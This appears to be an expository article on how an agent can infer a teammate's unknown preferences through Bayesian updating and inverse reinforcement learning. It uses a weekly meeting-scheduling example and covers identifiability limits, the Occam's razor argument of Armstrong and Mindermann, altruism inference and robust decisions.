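# Learning teammates' unknown preferences from repeated interaction

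## The problem and the basic Bayesian update

Agents that work together, whether people, robots or programs, can usually see what their teammates do but have to infer what those teammates want. An agent can do this by watching a teammate over many rounds and working out which preferences would explain the teammate's actions. It then uses the inferred preferences to choose its own part of the joint work. The usual approach is Bayesian. The agent represents the teammate's preferences as unknown numbers in a formula of known form, starts with a probability distribution over their possible values, and updates it each time the teammate acts.

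Several fields came to this approach separately. Game theorists needed it for games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. Economists wanted to estimate what people value from their choices, and computer scientists wanted machines that could learn a task by watching someone perform it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and computer scientists independently arrived at the same formula for choice probabilities. A younger field, ad hoc teamwork, studies agents that must cooperate with teammates they have never met. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022), Bayesian updating is the dominant way for these agents to infer what their teammates are like.

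### Teams, parameters and rounds

A team is a set of agents that act in the same environment and judge the result by a common measure, the team utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The learner, A, knows the form of its teammate B's utility function but not the utility parameter θ, which may be a single number or a long vector. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model of travellers' route preferences on Google Maps, researchers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The hypothesis space, Θ, is the set of values of θ that A considers possible.

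Meeting scheduling, a test case for such agents since at least 1996, gives a version of the problem small enough to compute by hand. A and B meet once a week. Each week B proposes a morning or an afternoon, and A, who keeps the calendar, then chooses the slot. θ is how much more B values a morning meeting than an afternoon one, and A considers three values possible: +1 (B prefers mornings), 0 (B does not care) and −1 (B prefers afternoons). A knows that it values an afternoon meeting 0.6 more than a morning one.

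Each week is one round of interaction, in which a situation arises, B acts, and A observes B's action and then acts too. The history h = (s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) lists the situation s and B's action a for each round so far. Before the first round, A has a prior p(θ), which gives a probability for each value in Θ. In the example, the prior is uniform, with one third for each value. After t rounds, A has a posterior p(θ | h), which gives the probabilities revised using the history.

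### One reward or several

The simplest case is a team with a single reward function that only one member knows. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, illustrate it with a maze. A person is trying to reach a target, and a learning agent can unlock doors but does not know where the target is. Each episode follows a fixed order. The learner commits to a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every state. The person sees this policy and responds with another, and afterwards the learner observes either the person's complete policy or only the path that the two of them took. There is no conflict of interest anywhere in this set-up, and A's ignorance is the main thing in the way. (Assistance games, where the informed partner may also teach on purpose, belong to the same family.)

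In the other setting, every member has a private utility function with its own parameter, and the team maximises the sum. Mirsky and colleagues' definition of ad hoc teamwork allows something close to this, provided that the individual objectives do not conflict with the common task. Their example is a football team whose contracts pay forwards for goals and midfielders for assists. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) observes that the vast majority of existing work gives the learner and all its teammates the same reward. In the paper's version, each agent gains only from certain goals, such as collecting apples but not oranges, so the learner must first find out whether cooperation is worth attempting. Teammates also display a noisy cue to their goals. Adding a component that learns to predict a teammate's actions helped more when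 the learner could see less of the teammate's goals, as one would expect if behaviour and cue carry overlapping information.

When utilities are private rather than shared, a teammate may already be giving weight to what the others want. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) therefore assigns each agent an intrinsic reward and a degree of altruism, and infers both from behaviour. If B knew that A likes afternoons and proposed them out of courtesy, A would wrongly infer that B likes them too, and would count its own preference twice when adding the two utilities. The scheduling example rules this out by assuming that B's proposals depend only on θ. It also assumes that one unit of utility for A is worth exactly one unit for B, since otherwise the sum would be meaningless.

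### Wants, skill, information and habit

θ describes what B wants, and plenty of behaviour has other causes. Take a household robot whose human partner always leaves it to carry the bulky objects. The partner may have planned the work that way, or may be unable to lift them. The example comes from Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, who draw the line as follows: capabilities determine which behaviours are feasible, and preferences help to explain which feasible behaviour a partner picks. Their method turns the usual problem round. It treats the goal and the reward as known and infers a list of yes-or-no capabilities, by simulating what a partner with each candidate list would have done and comparing the result with what the partner did. On 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative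 cooking game, comparison with a single planned course of action proved brittle, because people reach the same goal in many ways. Comparison with a varied set of plans gave substantially better estimates. So even here, with the reward given in advance, the inference about skill depended on an assumption about how people choose. Inference about wants depends on one in the same way.

Information is another confounder. B may propose an afternoon because of a dentist's appointment that A doesn't know about. Economists build such hidden information into their models. As Rawat and Rust explain, the decision maker in such a model always takes the best action given everything he or she knows, and the choices look random only because the observer lacks some of that information. The learner may also misunderstand the environment or how another agent sees it. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022)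 points out that this can lead the learner to mistake a cooperative move for a hostile one when inferring how cooperative an opponent is.

Choices also reflect habits, which *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) represents with parameters ψ, separate from the preference parameters θ, and it computes one posterior over both. ψ and θ are independent in the prior but become dependent in the posterior, because different combinations of preferences and habits may explain the same choices about equally well. Averaging over ψ gives a distribution over θ that includes the uncertainty about habits. Fixing ψ at a single best guess would make the preferences look more certain than they are.

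An older device, the "type", is a complete specification of everything private about a player: the payoff function, the resources behind it and the player's beliefs about the others. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) uses types to avoid an infinite regress. If two players do not know each other's payoffs, player 1's choice depends on what player 1 expects player 2's payoffs to be, on what player 1 expects player 2 to expect about player 1's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this by assuming that chance draws each player from a population of types, using a joint distribution that all players know. Each player knows its own type and has only a probability distribution over the types of the others.

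Harsanyi also showed that several kinds of uncertainty about a game can be treated as uncertainty about utilities. Players may not know the outcomes that their strategies produce, each other's utilities, or the strategies available to each other. Uncertainty about what another player has been told counts as uncertainty about strategies, because only a player who knows whether an event has happened can make their action depend on it. A strategy that a player cannot use is equivalent, for the purposes of the game, to one with a payoff so low that the player would never use it, so "cannot lift the box" and "hates lifting the box" are the same type. Treating them as the same does not hurt predictions of B within one fixed game. But it discards a good deal of useful information for a teammate who will meet B again in a different task, because an inability carries over from chore to chore in a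 way that a dislike of one chore may not. This is roughly why Tisnikar and colleagues keep the two separate.

Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the word "type" and broadened its meaning. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) defines a type as a player's preferences together with the rule for acting on them. In practice, the paper treats a type as a black-box program that takes in the whole history and returns a probability for each action, so a player of a given type can learn or hold grudges. The paper also drops the assumption that players know the true distribution of types, which was the controversial part of Harsanyi's proposal when it appeared, and considers agents whose list of types and prior may both be wrong. From here on, "type" has this broader sense, and θ refers only to preferences. In the scheduling example, all three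 hypotheses share the same choice rule, so a value of θ is enough to identify a type.

### From preferences to actions

To learn about θ from actions by any method, A needs a behaviour model, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each action for each value of θ. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how people's preferences relate to their behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science. The models in use are much cruder than such an account would be.

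Most of them are stated in terms of Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, less than one, that multiplies a future reward once for each step of delay. The most important quantity is Q*(s, a), the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to find good behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour and a description of the environment. The weekly meeting is about the smallest possible MDP. It has one state and two actions, and a proposal has no effect on later weeks, so comparing Q*(morning) with Q*(afternoon) only requires comparing B's utilities for the two slots.

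Optimal choice is the older of the two standard behaviour models. B always takes a best action, so each action that A observes tells A that no alternative was better:

Q*(s, a; θ) ≥ Q*(s, b; θ) for every alternative b.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used this to characterise all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. The conditions turn out to be linear. Write r for the list of rewards, one per state, and P for the matrix of transition probabilities when B follows the observed policy. The value of that policy in every state is then (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix, and this is a linear function of r. Let P_b be the matrix that results if B takes action b for one step instead. The observed policy is optimal exactly when

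(P − P_b)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

holds in every state and for every b. The rewards that pass all these tests make up the feasible set. Kleine Büning and colleagues extend the result to two agents, where it becomes more useful. Both matrices now depend on the policy to which A has committed, so when A changes its policy, B's response can supply new inequalities on the same r.

In the scheduling example, the update takes almost no algebra. If B proposes a morning, then θ ≥ 0, and A can rule out −1. If B proposes an afternoon the week after, then θ ≤ 0, and only 0 remains. This is fast but fragile. If B actually preferred mornings and proposed the afternoon by mistake, A would have eliminated the true value after two weeks and could never restore it, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero.

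Noisy-rational choice allows for slips. Every action has some chance, and better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q*(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b; θ)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions, including a. Economists call this rule logit, and in machine learning it goes by softmax or Boltzmann rationality. It entered Bayesian IRL with Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the standard model. The number β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably B picks what is best. At β = 0 B chooses at random and A can learn nothing; as β grows without limit the rule approaches optimal choice. What B stands to lose matters too: near-ties often go the wrong way, while costly mistakes are rare. Skalse and Abate list a third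 standard model, maximal causal entropy, which applies the same formula to a value function that itself rewards some randomness. For a one-step choice like B's it gives the same probabilities.

With two actions only the difference between their utilities counts. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(β U(morning)) gives

P(morning | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)).

In the example, β = 2, so B proposes a morning with probability 0.88 if θ = +1, 0.50 if θ = 0, and 0.12 if θ = −1.

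The noise in this formula has two interpretations, and A may need to act differently depending on which is right. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as the learner's confidence in the other agent's ability to choose well, so a departure from the best action is a mistake. In the economists' derivation, the agent makes no mistakes, but each action carries a random bonus that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the bonuses follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is the same formula. Suppose A is nearly certain that B prefers mornings, and B proposes an afternoon. On the first interpretation, A can treat the proposal as a mistake and book the morning. On the second, B probably has a reason for it this week, which A should take into account. A cannot distinguish the two cases from data on proposals alone. The scheduling example adopts the first interpretation,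 so B's part of the sum depends only on θ.

### Updating, week by week

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the behaviour model:

p(θ | h) = p(θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, θ) / Z.

Z is the sum of the numerator over all values in Θ, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If θ is continuous, the sum becomes an integral. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* gives this form of the formula for an opponent's degree of cooperativeness, a number between 0 and 1 whose estimate is revised after every move.

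We can simply multiply the probabilities if we make two assumptions, stated by Ramachandran and Amir. The first is that the observed agent is trying to maximise its reward and is not, for instance, experimenting. The second is that its policy stays the same whatever has happened before, so B's proposal in the third week does not depend on the slots that A fixed in the first two. Real colleagues often violate these assumptions, but making them keeps the arithmetic very simple.

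Suppose B proposes a morning in the first week. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood gives ⅓ × 0.88 = 0.294 for θ = +1, ⅓ × 0.50 = 0.167 for θ = 0, and ⅓ × 0.12 = 0.040 for θ = −1. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.500, gives posterior probabilities of 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. If B also proposes mornings in the next two weeks, A can repeat the step, using each posterior as the next prior, or update on all three weeks at once. The cubes of the three likelihoods are 0.683, 0.125 and 0.0017, which sum to 0.810, so the posterior probabilities are 0.84, 0.15 and 0.002.

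| Morning proposals so far | θ = +1 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 | Mean of θ | Team's expected gain from a morning slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.73 | +0.13 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.84 | +0.24 |

The hypothesis that B prefers afternoons quickly becomes improbable, but the hypothesis that B does not care remains plausible for longer. Each morning proposal multiplies the odds of +1 against −1 by 0.88/0.12, about 7.4, but the odds of +1 against 0 by only 0.88/0.50, about 1.8. Even an indifferent B would propose mornings three times in a row with probability 1/8.

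Only the number of proposals of each kind matters, not their order. A morning proposal followed by an afternoon one gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23. Under optimal choice, the same two weeks left θ = 0 as the only possible value. Here it is only the most probable value, and it remains quite possible that B has a real preference and slipped once.

A chooses the slot by comparing the expected team utility of the two options. Booking a morning instead of an afternoon adds θ to B's utility and subtracts 0.6 from A's, so the team's expected gain is the posterior mean of θ minus 0.6, as shown in the last column of the table. A should still book the afternoon after one morning proposal, but should book the morning after two. If the team had a single shared reward, known only to B, the posterior would be the same, but the 0.6 would no longer be subtracted and A would book the morning after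 the first proposal.

The first week shows how A benefits from keeping a whole distribution. The most probable value of θ is then +1, and an agent that adopted only that value would book the morning, expecting a gain of 0.4. But there is a one-in-three chance that B does not care, which would mean a loss of 0.6, and a 0.08 chance that B dislikes mornings, which would mean a loss of 1.6. Weighted by probability, the possible losses total 0.33, more than the possible gain of 0.23.

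The mean of θ also suffices in a more general setting. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when a learner is uncertain about the rewards in an MDP, the policy that is optimal for the average reward function also minimises the expected loss. This follows from the same linearity as under optimal choice. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its expected value depends only on the expected rewards. The theorem takes the learner's beliefs as given and does not account for anything the learner might learn from its own actions. That omission is harmless in the scheduling example because B makes the proposal before A chooses and ignores earlier slots.

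The same rule applies to larger problems but is harder to compute. With three hypotheses, Z is a sum of three terms. With one unknown reward per state, it is an integral over as many dimensions as there are states, and A must solve the MDP separately for every candidate reward function to compute the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing the integral by using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk needs only the ratio of the posterior at two neighbouring points, and Z cancels in that ratio. They also save work on the MDPs by keeping the current optimal policy and updating it only when a step makes it suboptimal. The average of the visited points then estimates the mean reward, which A needs in order to act.

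## What actions cannot reveal about preferences

With three hypotheses and a known β, A will eventually learn which value of θ is right, because each value gives a different probability of a morning proposal. Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only when their likelihoods differ. If each action has the same probability under two values of θ in every situation that comes up, A will still hold the prior odds between them after a thousand weeks.

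A utility parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) counts the environment's transition probabilities as part of the behaviour model, so A may be able to identify a reward in one environment but not in another. Two reward functions are equivalent if they yield the same policy. By watching B forever, A can learn B's policy and therefore which equivalence class contains B's true reward function, but not which member it is. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the class may be infinite in a fixed environment. If all the reward functions in the class lead to the same team action, A can use any of them.

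### Constants, scale and the teammate's own actions

Replacing B's utility U with cU + d, where c is positive, changes the total discounted reward of every policy to c times the old total plus d/(1 − γ), so whichever policy was best is still best. If B chooses optimally, it therefore behaves the same under U and under any positive affine transformation of U.

A does not need to know the constant d, because it raises B's utility equally for both slots. If the team has one shared reward, A does not need to know the scale c either, because A only needs to know which slot is better. But if the team adds up private utilities, the scale matters. For example, an optimal B proposes mornings whether θ is 1 or 0.1. If A values an afternoon 0.6 more than a morning, A should book the morning when θ is 1 and the afternoon when θ is 0.1.

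A can learn the scale of B's private rewards when B also pursues rewards whose size A knows. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who carries the same private reward θ, one number per state, from task to task, while each task adds a reward R that the learner knows. They prove that θ and θ′ lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. Adding a constant c to every state adds c to the value of every policy, because the discounted shares of time that a policy spends in the various states always sum to one. If θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, the task reward R = −θ′ can tell them apart. A person with θ′ then gets zero everywhere and is indifferent among all policies, while a person with θ gets θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some state i. In an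 environment where they can stay in i or move to j for good, staying is a mistake only for the person with θ. They conclude that a learner who has found θ up to a constant can act well in any new task.

In a game, the added "constant" may depend on what the other players do, and then it is no longer harmless. Suppose B's utility depends on both agents' actions, and add to it any function W of A's action alone. Whatever A does, W adds the same amount to each of B's options, so the differences between those options and the noisy-rational choice probabilities stay the same. Two games that differ only by such terms are strategically equivalent. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore try to learn players' utilities only up to strategic equivalence. They consider this enough for most practical purposes, partly because equivalent games have the same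 Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone).

A teammate's actions often reveal too little about its preferences for the team to cooperate well. Suppose A can write an agenda before each meeting, which lowers A's payoff by 0.5, and B gains either 1 or nothing from having one. The team should want the agenda only if B gains 1. B proposes the same meeting times in both cases, so A can't tell which case is true however many proposals it sees. The proposals don't show how A's own actions affect B, which A needs to know to be helpful. To learn this, A needs to see B do something that affects whether A writes the agenda, such as asking for one.

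### Strong preferences and firm choices

Noisy-rational choice seems to solve the problem of scale, because the frequency of B's morning proposals then depends on the size of θ as well as its sign. It does so only if A knows β. Rearranging the formula for P(morning | θ) gives

log [P(morning) / P(afternoon)] = βθ,

so the proposals reveal the product and nothing else. If B proposes mornings in 88% of weeks, βθ is 2. That fits θ = 1 with β = 2, but it fits θ = 0.5 with β = 4 and θ = 0.2 with β = 10 equally well. A strong preference held noisily looks like a weak one held firmly. The right slot depends on which it is: the team gains from a morning only if θ is above 0.6, which here means that β is below 3.33.

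The original example avoids this ambiguity because Θ contains only +1, 0 and −1. If β is positive, a B who proposes mornings 88% of the time must have θ = +1. If A also allows θ = 0.5, the ambiguity returns.

A known reward helps here as well. Suppose that on some weeks the afternoon slot comes with a lunch, and A knows that the lunch is worth 0.5 to B. The log odds of a morning proposal are then β(θ − 0.5). With θ = 1 and β = 2, B still proposes mornings in 73% of those weeks. With θ = 0.5 and β = 4, the figure falls to 50%. The two kinds of week give two equations for two unknowns. (A can sometimes arrange such weeks on purpose.)

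### Separating preferences from the decision rule

If β can be negative, the sign of θ is lost too. An agent with β = −2 tends to pick the worse option, and together with θ = −1 this again gives βθ = 2. Most people would call that reading absurd, but nothing in B's proposals counts against it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the difficulty is completely general. Their argument has five premises:

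1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function R and a planner p, where p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. All of the person's skill, biases and mistakes belong to p.
2. The most that observation can supply is the person's complete policy π, covering every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the evidence if p(R) = π.
3. For every reward function R, there is a planner that fits.
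4. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
5. The pair that we would consider reasonable is more complex than those absurd pairs.

The first three premises imply that observation alone cannot rule out any reward function. The other two imply that a preference for simple explanations, Occam's razor, would lead the observer to the wrong pair.

The third premise is easy to prove with a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. An observer who cannot exclude any R also cannot act safely on the person's behalf, because for every policy the observer might follow, there is some R under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

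The fourth premise needs a longer argument. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Any program that produces a fitting pair can be turned into a program for π by adding one short step, which applies p to R. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Adding a few lines of code to a program for π is enough to produce any of three degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. The first combines a planner that always returns π with a reward of zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both parts of the second, so its planner minimises immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. If B always proposes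 mornings, the first pair describes B as wanting nothing and acting from habit, the second as wanting only to do whatever B does, and the third as hating everything B does but doing it anyway.

The same reversal works on the true pair, (p, R). If −p is the planner that treats any reward the way p treats its negative, then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and its program is only slightly longer.

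The fifth premise is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a full account of someone's biases must specify how large each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Cultures also differ about what counts as rational, and individuals change their minds about it. Nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving the reasonable pair from a policy. These are decent reasons to believe the conjecture, though none is close to a proof. Much of the conclusion holds without the fifth premise, because reversing the true pair already shows that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

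Several possible changes to the measure of simplicity would not solve the problem. Counting running time as well as program length would not exclude the pair with a trivial reward, which takes no longer to run than π does. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward would still allow some degenerate pairs, because some have a trivial planner and one has a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in half of the situations and another in the rest.

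A more serious objection is that the proofs depend on the choice of programming language. They require a language in which the conversions between pairs are short, but one can invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and add that what makes a language "reasonable" is a long-standing open question. Still, an observer would have to know the true pair already to choose a language because it gives that pair the shortest description.

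Another reply is that people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and explain it by shared "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could have learned from behaviour alone.

An observer can also examine the agent's internal algorithm. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want her opponent Bob to win and be judging from his confident manner that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Her algorithm would show whether she estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided that the observer can tell what its variables represent, which is most of the difficulty with a human brain.

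The argument applies to an observer who assumes almost nothing about the planner, but a teammate can usually assume more. Assuming that β is positive is enough to rule out the reversed reading in the scheduling example. If A knows B's reward in some tasks, as with the lunch, it can study B's planner there and apply what it learns to other tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann see a large space to explore between assuming noisy rationality and assuming only simplicity. However, A cannot get such assumptions from B's proposals, and if one is wrong, everything A infers with its help may be wrong too.

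### What different environments reveal

Even if A knows B's decision rule, including β, A may not be able to tell from B's actions in a single environment whether B values an action for itself or for what follows from it. For example, a morning meeting might also give B a free day the week after. With γ = 0.9, a total advantage of 1 for mornings could come from an immediate advantage of 1 and a free day worth nothing to B, or from an immediate disadvantage of 0.8 and a free day worth 2, since −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1. B would propose mornings equally often in both cases as long as the rule about free days lasts. If the office abolished free days, B would keep proposing mornings in the first case but switch to afternoons in the second.

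Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly how much remains hidden. They use the maximal causal entropy model. Let π(a | s) be B's policy and P(s′ | s, a) the transition probabilities, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward function

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces the policy π, and v(s) is the total value that B expects from state s onwards. Every choice of v gives a different account of how B's satisfaction is spread over time. Counting unknowns leads to the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so n numbers remain free. In the original scheduling problem n is 1, and the one free number is the harmless constant.

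A second environment can remove nearly all of this freedom. Suppose A also sees B act, with the same reward function, under different transition probabilities or a different discount factor. The formula then gives two expressions for r, with two unknown value functions. Setting them equal gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough for these equations to fix the values up to constants, either r is determined up to a constant or no reward function fits both policies. If none fits, A learns that one of its assumptions is false. Environments that barely differ satisfy the condition in theory but help little in practice, because small errors in the estimated choice frequencies become large errors in r.

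A known deadline can take the place of a second environment. As the deadline approaches, fewer future rewards remain, and the change in B's choices helps to separate present from future rewards. This fails if B's situation follows a fixed cycle. For example, if office weeks and travel weeks alternate regardless of what B does, adding c to every office-week reward and subtracting c/γ from every travel-week reward does not change B's behaviour.

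These results apply only when A knows the decision rule. They do not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

### Intrinsic reward or altruism

Actions are more ambiguous in a team because B may propose a slot for A's sake, a possibility the scheduling example has so far excluded. If B gives weight λ to A's welfare, then B's apparent preference for mornings when working with A is r − 0.6λ, where r is B's intrinsic preference. An apparent preference of 1 fits a self-interested B (λ = 0, r = 1), a considerate B who likes mornings enough to outweigh A's dislike of them (λ = 1, r = 1.6), and a spiteful B (λ = −1, r = 0.4). The team's true gain from a morning would be 0.4, 1.0 or −0.2 respectively, so A should book the afternoon if B is spiteful.

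Observing B work with someone else resolves this. Let C be a colleague who values mornings 0.5 more than afternoons, and suppose B knows this. B's apparent preference when working with C is r + 0.5λ, which is 1 for the self-interested B, 2.1 for the considerate one and −0.1 for the spiteful one. With β = 2, the three types of B would propose mornings in 88%, 99% and 45% of weeks, respectively.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* extends this idea to games with many steps. Each agent maximises its intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. A λ of 1 means that it values the others' welfare as much as its own, and a negative λ means that it wants to harm them. For groups of n, an observer watches each agent from a pool of n + 1 in two different groups. The paper proves that the observer can then determine every λ exactly,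 and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if and only if the two groups give each agent sufficiently different dynamics. A wrong λ can fit an agent's actions in one group if the inferred rewards are wrong in a way that compensates, but the same λ and rewards will not fit its actions in the other group. Changing partners therefore serves the same purpose as the second environment in Cao and colleagues' work. The proof assumes that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, treat all partners alike, and play noisy-rational responses to one another with a known β.

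The paper's better method drops the last assumption. It first infers a posterior over the agents' policies from their recorded play. It then weights each candidate set of rewards by how close those policies are to noisy-rational responses under those rewards, averaging over β. In simulated three-player games with 512 states, the method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with the same total amount of data from one group, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. A more conventional Bayesian method, which computes the likelihood of the play directly, had errors of 0.040 and 0.059, so it was still quite accurate with a single group in these games. The priors may partly explain that result.

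The practical test was a version of Overcooked with three slightly antisocial chefs, playing two at a time. The learner had to use recordings of their play to construct a new partner with any chosen level of altruism. The multi-group method produced a partner close to one built from the true rewards. A competing method, which learned from one pair of chefs, failed to separate the chefs' hostility from their tastes. Raising its partner's intended altruism did not help the other chef and sometimes made that chef do worse. All the chefs were simulated and played the kind of equilibrium the theory describes, so the results do not show how well the multi-group method would separate tastes from kindness in people.

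### Acting well without knowing which reward is true

A often has to choose a slot without a second environment, another colleague or a lunch to offer. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set, and they call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the decision at hand. If it is zero, some action is best under every reward function that fits the data, so the remaining ambiguity does not affect this decision, however large the set is.

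Suppose A has learned that βθ = 2 and knows only that β lies between 2 and 5, so θ lies between 0.4 and 1. The team loses at most 0.2 if A books the morning (when θ = 0.4) and at most 0.4 if A books the afternoon (when θ = 1). The robust choice is therefore the morning, with an uninformativeness of 0.2. A Bayesian A might still prefer the afternoon. For example, if its prior puts 80% on θ = 0.4 and 20% on θ = 1, the mean of θ is 0.52 and the afternoon is better. Data never correct the prior within an equivalence class, so A cannot rely on the usual defence of a questionable prior, that enough data will correct it. This makes the case for caution stronger here than in most Bayesian problems, although an A with good independent grounds for its prior would throw information away by ignoring it.

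Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the size of the problem with a simulated person who assigns values to three kinds of object along a road. The task is to estimate how much better one policy is than another by that person's values, and the true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, left a feasible set of rewards for which the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas a reward picked arbitrarily from the set could be wrong by 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not determine which policy the person preferred.

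## Assumptions about the domain that narrow the hypotheses

A's calendar has had only two slots so far. Suppose instead that meetings can start every half hour from 9:00 to 16:30, five days a week, which gives 80 slots. If B may value each slot differently, θ becomes a list of 80 numbers. At one meeting a week, A will not see B act on most slots often enough to learn each number separately. A needs some reason to think that B's attitude to one slot is evidence about B's attitude to others.

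### Learning without assumptions

In an extreme case, B either likes or dislikes each slot, and A considers every pattern of likes and dislikes equally probable. There are 2⁸⁰ patterns, roughly 10²⁴. Each time A learns whether B likes a slot, it can discard half of the remaining patterns. After 79 slots, two patterns remain, which differ only on the last slot, and A still gives each a probability of one half. A has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but its prior does not connect one slot with another, so it can predict nothing about a slot it has not seen.

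Learning theorists measure this kind of freedom by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *Recovering utility* (2023) treats preference learning as a classification task, in which the learner predicts which option of each pair a person will choose. The VC dimension of a class of preferences is the size of the largest set of pairs for which each possible combination of choices is perfectly fitted by some member of the class. A perfect fit on such a set is worthless as evidence, because the class would have fitted any other choices equally well. Rankings of 80 slots without ties have a VC dimension of 79, since 79 comparisons that link all the slots without forming a loop can come out in any combination.

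*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) applies a classic theorem to preferences: a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Learnable means that some fixed number of randomly drawn choices lets the learner, with high probability, predict nearly all later choices, whichever preference in the class is the true one. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) warns that with a very rich class the learner may mistake noise for preference, but proves that an estimator can converge on the true preference even when the VC dimension is infinite. The class has to be closed, which roughly means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. A finite VC dimension also gives a single bound on the speed of convergence for the whole class. Mild assumptions can therefore be enough for A to learn the true preference eventually, but A needs stronger ones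 to know how long that will take.

### Grouping similar outcomes

The simplest strong assumption is that B values all the slots in a group equally. If A groups the slots into half-days, A has to learn ten values instead of 80.

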